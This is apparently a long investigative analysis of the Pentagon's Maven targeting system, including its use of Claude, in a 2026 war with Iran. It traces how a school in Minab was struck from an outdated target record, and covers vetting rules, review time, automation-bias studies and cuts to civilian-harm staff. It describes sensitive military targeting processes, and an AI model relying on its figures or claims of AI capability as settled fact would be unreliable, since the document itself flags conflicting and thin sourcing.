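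A later article in The Decoder says that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The Washington Post had described hundreds of suggestions during planning, and 1,000 is roughly the number of targets that US forces said they struck in the first 24 hours. The Decoder seems to have combined the two figures.

Claims about legal work are weaker still. Air Force Times, which also carried Livingstone's article, says that Claude drafts automated legal justifications for strikes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says only that the Pentagon is "reportedly" using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. Neither describes the documents or says whether military lawyers correct them or simply sign them.

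Claude's place in Maven became uncertain as the war began. Because Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Baker writes that swapping one language model for another is often a simple configuration change, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Either way, the Pentagon can replace Claude without replacing the target database or the image recognition.

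### A moving vehicle

Targeting a vehicle starts with a sensor, such as a drone camera. A recognition model draws a box around the vehicle and labels it. An analyst checks the label, the software places the vehicle on the map, and the target enters the workflow while a sensor follows it. Maven then ranks the forces that could reach it in time, an officer decides, and a crew attacks.

There may be no earlier file on this vehicle, so the targeting decision depends on the first identification. If the model mislabels a farm truck as a missile launcher and the analyst agrees, Maven will still find the best aircraft to attack it.

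A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows that an attack can go wrong even when Maven labels an object correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book and earlier reporting by NPR, describes how US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

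According to the only survivor, Barakat, the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

The software had correctly found a vehicle but had not established who was inside or whether they were a threat, and the commander needed to know both. A more accurate vehicle detector would not have helped the three men and might have found them sooner.

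According to Manson, Microsoft found it too hard to separate detailed categories in the early models and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, sometimes from a difference of three pixels. A model with only two categories can score well because its task is easier, but the label "person" doesn't help a commander distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or an adult from a child.

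### How accurate the recognition was

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

The figures come from tests of object identification. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, describes this task as part of Maven's wider job of finding potential targets. The figures do not mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong place, because people were supposed to check the labels and many targets came from other sources. They also do not cover Claude's summaries or the accuracy of old target records.

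A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a model makes. Two models could each be right 60% of the time, but one might mostly miss real launchers, leaving a threat to American forces, while the other might mostly label civilian vehicles such as school buses as launchers, putting civilians in danger.

Trajectory Magazine reports that Maven's first algorithm reached about 80% accuracy at identifying people, vehicles and different types of building in drone footage within a week of starting combat trials in 2017. The lower results in 2024 may reflect different images and categories rather than a decline in Maven's performance.

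Maven's recognition improved with use. Manson says one of the main advances came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when the United States used Maven to look for Russian equipment. In one case, the United States passed on the location of what it believed was a mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but it gives no new recognition rate. Current models probably do better than the earlier 60%, but outsiders can't say by how much because the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer rate either.

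The confidence score cannot replace testing. In 2021 Air Force general Daniel Simpson said an experimental targeting system, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while showing 90% confidence. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A model can produce a high score because a new scene resembles the wrong training examples.

People can compensate for some of this when they know what to look for. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon project noticed that an algorithm worked less well as the weather changed, and they had the developers adjust it. Probasco also found that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could do this because they could compare the label with the image in front of them.

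### A building from an old record

Maven can also show a fixed building on the same map without using image recognition. It imports the building's target record, displays the site and lets planners add it to a strike plan. The matching software can then recommend a weapon, and an officer can approve the attack. If the record lists a school as part of a naval base, the school can be attacked even when every later step works as designed.

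Semafor's sources said the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites in Iran usually came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Defense One describes a larger role for Maven, which it says cross-references the DIA's databases with other information to generate possible targets before and during a war. Both accounts could be true if many of the "suggested" targets were old entries that the software had selected and put in order. A site could then appear as a new recommendation even though the information behind it was ten years old.

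Better recognition alone would not correct such an entry. A perfect model could correctly label the structure at the Minab site as a building without detecting the error. To detect it, software would have to compare the site's current appearance with its recorded use.

The military had software that could do part of this check. Semafor describes image recognition that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel to find changes. But reviewers commonly sent it a target only after noticing something odd, and Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison at Minab. A reviewer who trusted the old record had little reason to request it. Running the comparison on every fixed target would have removed the need for a reviewer to notice something first, but analysts would then have had to pick out new schools from many other changes, such as new sheds and car parks.

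## How people check targets and how speed affects them

Software can put a building on a list of targets, but under US rules people have to confirm what the building is and whether an attack would be lawful. For a deliberate target, they do this in several rounds, some possibly years before a war, but none of these checks stopped the attack on the Minab school.

The most detailed public rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported the manual's disclosure and quoted its warning that careless work on targets can have "negative strategic repercussions". The Joint Chiefs let each command adapt parts of the process and may have revised the rules since 2016. CENTCOM has not said which procedures it used in February 2026, so the manual shows how the checks are meant to work but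 not what happened before this strike.

### Who checks what

| Stage | Who does it | What they ask | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | CIA, DIA, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and National Security Agency (NSA) | Is the site what the record describes? | Before the target joins a list; normally takes up to 10 working days, or 48 hours if urgent |
| Validation for planning | A senior officer, on a lawyer's recommendation | Would an attack be lawful and serve the commander's goals? | While planners prepare for a possible war |
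| Validation for attack | Planners, then the commander or a board | Should US forces attack it in this operation? | When planners choose targets for the operation |
| Final review | Reviewers whom public accounts do not identify | Does the target still look legitimate? | 24 to 48 hours before the strike |

In vetting, the four agencies look at nine elements of a target's file, including the target's location and function, the written description and the sources behind it. Each agency then votes to agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. If an agency doesn't answer in time, the staff have to tell the commander, or the officer who validates the target, that a vote is missing. They can't count the missing vote as an abstention.

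The four votes can amount to much less than four independent checks, because each agency votes only on what its own kind of intelligence shows and abstains if it has none. An NSA analyst with no intercepted messages about a minor building in Minab would have abstained. The DIA would have been voting on an entry in a database it oversees. The NGA, whose analysts study satellite images, was probably the most likely to notice a new wall and a play area. No public account says whether the agencies voted on this target, or when.

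The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", but they let commanders skip it and accept a higher risk. The agencies normally vet about 20 targets per session, and a command has to give reasons if it wants to submit more or get an answer sooner. Saving vetting for sites that are easy to misread would be sensible, but it could leave out a building that everyone believes is part of a naval base.

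The military validates targets twice. During planning, a legal adviser makes a recommendation on the target and a senior officer, typically the command's head of operations, decides whether it belongs on the list. Later, when planners choose targets for an operation, they also have to consider factors that change from week to week, such as the risk to civilians nearby. They rank the targets, and the commander or a board approves the ranked list.

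Military experts told Semafor that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. That is probably right, but the lawyer and the operations officer rely on the intelligence they receive, so someone else would have had to identify the school first.

### Rules for old targets

Several rules in the manual are meant to keep target records from going out of date. Each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a target may be. A target that passes the limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. CNN's sources described alerts warning that old intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", which would fit this rule. CENTCOM's limit isn't public, but a ten-year limit would make little sense for buildings that people can convert to another use in a few months.

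The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want commands to review the target lists in existing war plans at least every three years, and they recommend rechecking each aim point every five. In that check, an analyst has to use current imagery to confirm the "status and function" of the building. If the aim point on the school dated from before 2016, it would have been due for two checks by February 2026, both when the fence and the separate entrance were visible from above. But the five-year interval is only a recommendation, and the reporting doesn't give a date for the first aim point on the building.

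Under the 2016 rules, only the military's cruise missile support agencies may create, maintain or delete aim points for Tomahawks. The New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the school strike, so either the rule had changed or the report leaves out a step. If a support agency did take part, yet another office worked on the building without noticing that it was a school.

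Under the rules, a target goes back to the intelligence agencies between scheduled reviews only if someone has seen a significant change in what the site is used for. An analyst saw changes at Minab in 2019, but the note went into a system that the people managing the target list didn't use.

### The last look before a strike

Human reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that they are legitimate, according to Semafor's sources. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone did this final check on the Minab target, or who did it.

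A review this late is good for catching recent changes, such as refugees moving into a barracks. It is less likely to catch a change from ten years earlier, because the fence would look like a permanent part of the compound. The day before the strike was a Friday, the weekly day of rest in Iran, so a fresh image would probably have shown an empty schoolyard. A reviewer would have needed an older picture from a school day, or a map, to tell what the yard was for.

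David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, since an officer approves the targets in every detailed account of the process. But this tells us little about how good the check was, because an officer can make a final decision by spending ten minutes with a recent image or by approving a whole page of entries at once.

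### The pace of the first day

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls "a tenfold increase" over what was possible before the system existed. The total passed 3,000 within days, according to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's total was roughly three times that average.

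The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a slightly different total of 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. It also points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause after grave harm to civilians. The deaths at Minab on the first morning therefore did not automatically slow the strikes.

These numbers count the targets that US forces attacked, though people often treat them as the number of targets AI produced. There is much less information about the stages before an attack.

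| What people counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Targets Maven suggested before the war | Hundreds | Two people who spoke to The Washington Post |
| Targets people reviewed, approved or rejected | No public figure | None |
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS |
| Targets struck within days | More than 3,000 | Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder |
| Targets struck in the first 38 days | More than 13,000 | White House, as cited by Klare |

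The number of rejected targets would be especially useful for judging the review. If officers had turned down 200 of 1,200 suggestions, that would be decent evidence that they were examining them, whereas turning down only two would mean that either the list was excellent or the review was weak. French admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's top officer for digital transformation, told the Wall Street Journal that the number of targets people can nominate with AI is "just skyrocketing". Nominated targets still have to pass the checks.

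CSIS doesn't explain how it got the tenfold increase. It cites an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book who says that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain, so the figure may have a similar origin. The number of targets struck in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Many of the fixed sites had been on American lists for years, so 1,000 strikes in a day doesn't mean that anyone found and checked 1,000 targets that day.

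Semafor uses the claim that Maven cut the work from hours to minutes to describe planning a strike, which people can now do by clicking and dragging in one program instead of spending hours or days on it. Planning a whole mission used to take weeks and typically involved about 40 specialists, and military leaders told the Wall Street Journal that AI could reduce the time to days. Faster planning doesn't make it quicker to establish whether a building is still a naval facility. It may even make mistakes harder to catch, because slower planning happened to give specialists more time to raise doubts.

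In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 people. That cell handled time-critical targets, which have to be hit before they disappear. The comparison shows that a small staff can run a fast process, but it is little help in estimating how many people it takes to keep thousands of old records accurate.

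### How much time a reviewer might have

If the number of reviewers stays the same, checking more targets per day leaves less time for each. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 reviewers are on duty at every moment of a 24-hour day, giving them 28,800 minutes in total. If one reviewer checks each target, they can spend 288 minutes, nearly five hours, on each of 100 targets, or 28.8 minutes on each of 1,000. If two people must check every target, each reviewer has 14.4 minutes per target when there are 1,000.

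These times are far shorter than those in the 2016 manual. At about 20 targets a session, the intelligence agencies would need 50 sessions to vet 1,000 targets. Held one after another, the sessions would take 500 working days, or about two years, at the normal speed. Urgent 48-hour sessions would still take 100 days. The agencies can run sessions in parallel, but a command that decides to recheck a large target list shortly before a war will probably not finish in time.

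Less time may also mean that reviewers catch fewer errors. The expected number of wrong strikes is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of targets, e is the share of records that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Say that US forces plan to strike 1,000 targets and 1% of the records are wrong. That makes ten bad records. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, one wrong strike is left. If they catch only 50%, there are five.

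In a slower campaign of 100 targets, where 1% of the records are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.1. With 1,000 targets and equally good checks, it rises to 1. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, it rises to 5, which is 50 times as many as in the slower campaign. To strike 1,000 targets without increasing the expected number of wrong strikes, reviewers would have to catch 99% of the errors, or they could keep catching 90% if the share of wrong records fell to 0.1%.

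All of these inputs are invented, and nobody outside the military knows the real ones. The example's biggest omission is the work people did months or years earlier. A deliberate target should reach the final review after vetting and at least one validation, so reviewers don't have to establish everything about it in half an hour. If the earlier checks were good, 28.8 minutes could be plenty. At Minab, the earlier checks added little protection because the record was already wrong when people reused it.

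The formula also treats every error as equally easy to catch, but in practice c depends on the kind of error. A reviewer might notice a typing mistake in the coordinates immediately, while even a careful reviewer with all day to check could miss an old description that agrees with every other document in the file. Half an hour is enough time to open a map service and see a play area. If reviewers had about that long for the Minab target, checking the wrong thing explains the failure better than a lack of time does. They may have had much less time, especially if they were also preparing new targets.

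In the example, a strike on an abandoned warehouse and a strike on a full school each count as one error. Reviewers could sensibly spend less time on a radar station in the desert and more on a building in a town. This would reduce expected deaths even if the number of wrong strikes stayed the same.

### What experiments show about trusting AI

Reviewers with plenty of time may still miss errors because of automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from a teammate and could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the teammate as an AI or a human analyst,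 and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was correct.

People who knew the least about AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after getting AI advice. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. But switching was not always a mistake, since the AI was often right.

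A better measure is whether people switched in the right direction. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds and knew little about AI, only about half of the relevant switches corrected a wrong answer. The rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the AI did as much harm as good. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of the switches were corrections. These participants weren't very good at recognising aircraft, but they had some sense of when to follow the AI's advice, and it improved their results even though much of it was wrong.

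Soldiers may respond differently to AI advice than members of the public do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

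The cadets were roughly half as likely as the civilians to follow bad advice, and military training may be part of the reason. They were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, against 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. The difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for skill. Still, the cadets volunteered for the study, and they took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common.

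Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make ignoring good advice a bigger problem than following bad advice. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The calculation uses 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 rounds with AI advice that one would expect from five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions. The researchers caution that they couldn't separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

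Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust sensibly. Trusting a tested adviser more is ordinarily a good habit, but in this experiment the description had no connection to whether the advice was correct. An officer could make a similar mistake by trusting Maven's output on a particular building because the Pentagon has approved Maven as a whole.

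Other research suggests that trust can grow as a system improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model may therefore not fix the problem, because reviewers who see the software get hundreds of targets right have less reason to examine the next one. A 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti found that the most effective remedies were designs that made people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

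Research on serving personnel has often measured attitudes rather than mistakes. Kahn and colleagues summarise work from 2024 and 2025 by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military participants trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how to use and supervise it. That is mildly reassuring, although people who express careful views in a survey can still approve a long list of targets with little checking when they are tired.

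Accidents have happened both when people relied on automated systems and when they overrode them. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved had an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

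The experiments test how people respond when an AI gives them wrong advice. They don't test how people respond when software displays an old record without a warning, because participants had no chance to correct an answer unprompted. This gap matters for Minab because the untested case is closer to a reviewer looking at the school's entry in Maven. If CNN's sources are right that commanders approved targets despite alerts about old data, those commanders trusted the software too little, at least on that point.

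### Whether human review can keep up

Several people who know military AI well worry that it could weaken human review of targets. Shanahan, who led Project Maven, told Semafor that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Military officials made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal, describing the attitude they fear as "The computer said to do this." In the same report, Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studied the Scarlet Dragon exercises, called the danger of handing decisions to AI "a serious concern" and said the safeguards were "underinvested in now". Her own research also documented how much 20 people could do with the software.

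Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House gave the strongest warning, saying in remarks Klare quotes that human approval could become "a mere formality". All of these people were warning about where the process could go, not describing what happened to the Minab target. Their experience makes the warnings worth taking seriously, but the warnings are not evidence that a particular reviewer trusted Maven too much.

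The problem may also have less to do with individual psychology than the term "automation bias" suggests, because a military could instruct people, through its own procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Israel's Lavender system, which searches databases for suspected combatants, may be an example. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the way Israel used the system reflected the confidence level its commanders were willing to accept. If so, training operators to be more sceptical would have limited effect, because their superiors had already decided how much doubt was acceptable.

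Supporters of Maven reply that people never checked targets as thoroughly as critics imagine. Officers cited by the Wall Street Journal said human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence the military typically collects. Cukor estimated that analysts spent only 3% of their time on analysis before Maven, so software that gathers the data should give them far more time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster", and CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

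The argument is a good one, and Cukor's estimate suggests how large the benefit might be. If Maven eliminated all of the gathering, which is surely too generous an assumption, analysts could spend 100% of their time on analysis instead of 3%, about 33 times as much. If they handled ten times as many targets, each target would still get more than three times as much attention as before. But if a command used the gain to do the same work with one-hundredth of the staff, as in the Scarlet Dragon comparison, each target would get only a third as much attention as before.

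Whether the software improves checking depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. There is little evidence so far that they have used it to protect civilians. Shabibi found no sign that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, though the systems have improved greatly since. Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon had also lost many of the specialists whose job was to look for civilians near a target. CNN's sources said that in the last weeks before the first strikes, Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets while old records of fixed sites went unchecked.

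## The cuts to civilian-harm review

A civilian-harm review starts from the people near a target rather than from the target's record, as vetting does, so it gives the military another chance to notice a school that is mislabeled in the record. The Pentagon had cut most of the staff who did these reviews by the time the war with Iran began.

### What civilian-harm specialists do

Before a campaign, specialists map what planners call the civilian environment. Former staff told ProPublica that this gives a detailed picture of a country's infrastructure and how ordinary people move around. Planners can use it to estimate who will be in a building at a given hour. A school in Iran may be full late on a Saturday morning and empty at midnight, so the timing of a strike can matter as much as the choice of weapon.

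Specialists also check and update the no-strike list. No official has publicly said whether the Minab school was on it. If it was, the building was on both the no-strike list and the target list, and nobody compared them. If it wasn't, the no-strike list was missing the school, as the target record was.

Some specialists work as a red team, arguing against a plan to find its mistakes. They sometimes pushed back on planned strikes, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation carried by Defense One.

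After an attack, civilian-harm reviewers assess reports of civilian deaths, find out what went wrong and turn the lessons into training. This work has suffered too. Admiral Cooper said in May that CENTCOM had one active civilian casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions in Iran. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents there, though Israeli strikes presumably caused some of them. When a senator asked Cooper about reports of 22 damaged schools, he replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that," according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

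### Where the posts came from

In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, apologised, and in January 2022 he ordered a plan to reduce such deaths. The Department of Defense published it that August as the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Pentagon meant to finish by the end of September 2025.

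Under the plan, the Pentagon placed specialists in its regional commands and opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to train staff, collect data and support the commands. Congress had already required the Center by law, so a defense secretary can't formally close it without Congress.

The programme was still incomplete when the cuts began. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that seven of the objectives were "mostly" complete by February 2025 and the rest partly complete. But an objective could count as mostly complete even if nearly half of its actions were well behind. Only three of ten commands showed they had even partially addressed the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans, and it is unclear whether those plans included CENTCOM's plan for Iran.

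### How far the cuts went

Most accounts put the overall reduction at about 90%, but they count different groups of people. Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation gives the lowest figure for remaining staff, fewer than 20 in the whole department. Figures for the Center come from its unreleased annual report, as described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. In a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), Democratic senators also say that the Pentagon eliminated the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most sensitive raids, and removed specialists from teams that develop targets.

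| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Whole department | No figure | Fewer than 20 | Bloomberg, as summarised by Erfan |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| CENTCOM | 10 | 1 | Admiral Cooper, as cited by The Intercept |
| CENTCOM | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Joint Special Operations Command | 3 | 0 | ProPublica for the team's size, Senator Luján's office for its elimination |

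The two starting figures for CENTCOM may differ because one counts authorised posts and the other counts filled posts. CENTCOM said it needed at least nine specialists to function. ProPublica reported in March that the Pentagon had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, but did not say when, so these people may have arrived after the school was hit.

No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan. The claim is important, but its public basis is rather thin, since Erfan relies on a Bloomberg report that cites officials involved in an unpublished inquiry. It is plausible because CENTCOM had one specialist and more than 1,000 targets on the first day. But it doesn't establish that the cuts caused the strike, and NPR (2026) cautioned against drawing that link when it reported on CENTCOM's staffing in March.

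### Why the Pentagon made the cuts

Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth regarded the focus on protecting civilians as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later promised generals and admirals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's civilian leadership instead called the programme redundant in a February 2025 memo and asked for Congress to repeal the law behind it. In *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one Army official described folding the Center into other offices as streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining".

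Some critics of the programme also argued that the laws of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders too hesitant to act quickly. Delay is a reasonable concern when the target is a missile launcher, because its crew could fire while a specialist questions the strike. The concern is weaker for fixed buildings, which planners can study for months. The programme does partly duplicate existing safeguards, but a second check can catch errors that the first one misses.

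Military commanders mostly disagreed with the Army. Early in 2025 Hegseth asked them whether to cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, and the commands for nuclear and cyber forces rejected all three options. WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) describes the commanders' objections as unanimous. That is a fair description of their opposition to ending the programme, but most accepted a deep cut when Hegseth did not offer the option of keeping it whole.

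CENTCOM pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists. Its leaders used Hegseth's own terms, writing that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". They also warned that cutting it would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Even the option of a 65% cut, applied proportionally, would have left CENTCOM with five or six people, fewer than the nine it said it needed.

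Saving money was probably not the main reason for the cuts. Officials estimated that all of the civilian-protection work had previously cost around $80 million, a tiny amount for the Pentagon.

Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision by April 2026, according to the DoD Inspector General, but the commands and the Army had already acted. One command largely gave up its civilian-harm staff and duties as early as March 2025, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors. The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might be violating the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have.

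Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied to a draft of these findings in December 2025. He argued that the department obeyed the law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian harm and the Center still had full-time staff. He rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan and said the Center should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". The Inspector General answered that the law requires the official and the Center to perform specific tasks, not merely to exist. Wes Bryant, who ran harm assessments at the Center until the Pentagon forced him out, told The Intercept that it had become "a shell on paper".

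In April 2026, a few weeks after the strike, Colby sent Hegseth a proposal to restore the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the original workforce and almost exactly what nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. The proposal would let every regional command rebuild a team and would move the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff, which works across the services. ProPublica reported in August that the Pentagon could soon partly revive the programme, but the Pentagon did not answer its questions about the plan.

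### The AI assistant and the abandoned database

As the Center lost staff, it developed an AI assistant for civilian-harm assessments. The Center's unreleased annual report, dated 4 April 2026, describes a prototype that gave AskSage, the Army's AI platform, access to civilian-harm data so that military staff could quickly analyse information about the civilian environment during an operation. In one Army training exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97%, and several other Army units asked for access.

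A 97% reduction would cut ten hours of work to 18 minutes. One specialist could then produce as many assessments as about 33 people working without the assistant, which in theory would more than replace the staff CENTCOM lost. But the figure comes from one exercise and measures only speed. The Intercept gives no figure for how often the assistant missed a school or a clinic. If the Minab school was missing from the data, the assistant could have quickly produced a falsely reassuring assessment. Someone would still have to persuade an officer to remove a target.

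The Center worked on another tool, connected to Maven and meant to give commands in the field a fuller picture of the civilian environment. A defense official told The Intercept that it provided a "better layer of protection". There is no public evidence that CENTCOM used either tool to check targets in Iran.

The timing and Hegseth's stated views suggest that he wanted a smaller programme, and that the people left in it looked for ways to do more work. This differs from what The Intercept's headline could suggest, which is that the Pentagon fired people because AI could do their jobs.

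The Pentagon also abandoned a database of civilian harm that the Army was building. Staff were supposed to start using it in October 2025, but the Inspector General reports that user testing had found it "unusable". The database would have stored reports of past incidents in a standard format, which might have helped investigators recognise repeated mistakes. It was not designed to warn planners about a school that had not yet been attacked.

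### Would a full team have caught the error?

Former specialists told ProPublica that their programme could have made a difference in Iran. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they give a specific reason. Under the old framework, teams would have begun mapping the civilian environment and updating the no-strike list months before the war. A specialist listing schools in Minab would not have had to start from the target record, and so could have avoided repeating the error in it.

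The school would have been hard to leave off such a map. Erfan reports that a 2018 satellite picture showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, and others found signs of a school in later images. ProPublica cites visual investigations that found the building marked as a school on maps since at least 2013, which would mean it was a school before the fence separated it from the base. Once the school was on the no-strike list, software could have compared its location with the planned aim points and shown the conflict.

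The number of targets makes this less certain. Suppose specialists had 40 working days to review 1,000 targets for the first day. Ten people would each have to review 2.5 targets a day, which seems manageable. One person would have to review 25, leaving about 19 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The 40 days are hypothetical, and planners were still adding targets shortly before the war. The Pentagon knew that scale could be a problem and had asked for a study of it, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). Still, a computer can compare the aim points for 1,000 targets with a list of schools about as easily as those for 100, although making a good list of schools is slow.

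The specialists might not have been fully independent of the target record, because the Pentagon had chosen the DIA, which also oversees the target databases, to produce analysis of the civilian environment. A team that relied on DIA products without looking at a map or a recent image could have repeated the old error in the record.

Commanders could also have gone ahead without the civilian-harm review. Specialists advised them, and no public account describes a rule that a specialist had to approve every target. People discussing Minab sometimes confuse this review with vetting, the check described as "optional" in The Decoder's article. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

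Commanders who approved targets despite alerts about old intelligence might have ignored a specialist too, although a warning that a building is a school is much harder to dismiss than a warning that a file is out of date. One defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

There are no good data on how often these teams caught such mistakes. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measure the action plan's effects, but the Pentagon declined. The American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, most of them in two strikes. The campaign took place while the programme was losing its staff, which fits the argument that the cuts were dangerous, but other changes under Hegseth could also explain the deaths.

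A full team would probably have found the school if it had worked on the Iran plan for months. It would have been much less likely to do so if called in during the final rush, especially if it had to check the target list one entry at a time.

The review could have saved lives even if nobody had noticed the wrong aim point. Specialists studying the naval base would have had reason to record the school next door and ask when children were there. Planners could then have struck the base at night, when the school was empty, unless they thought the Iranian commander reported to be at the site would have left by then.

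## Competing accounts of what AI contributed

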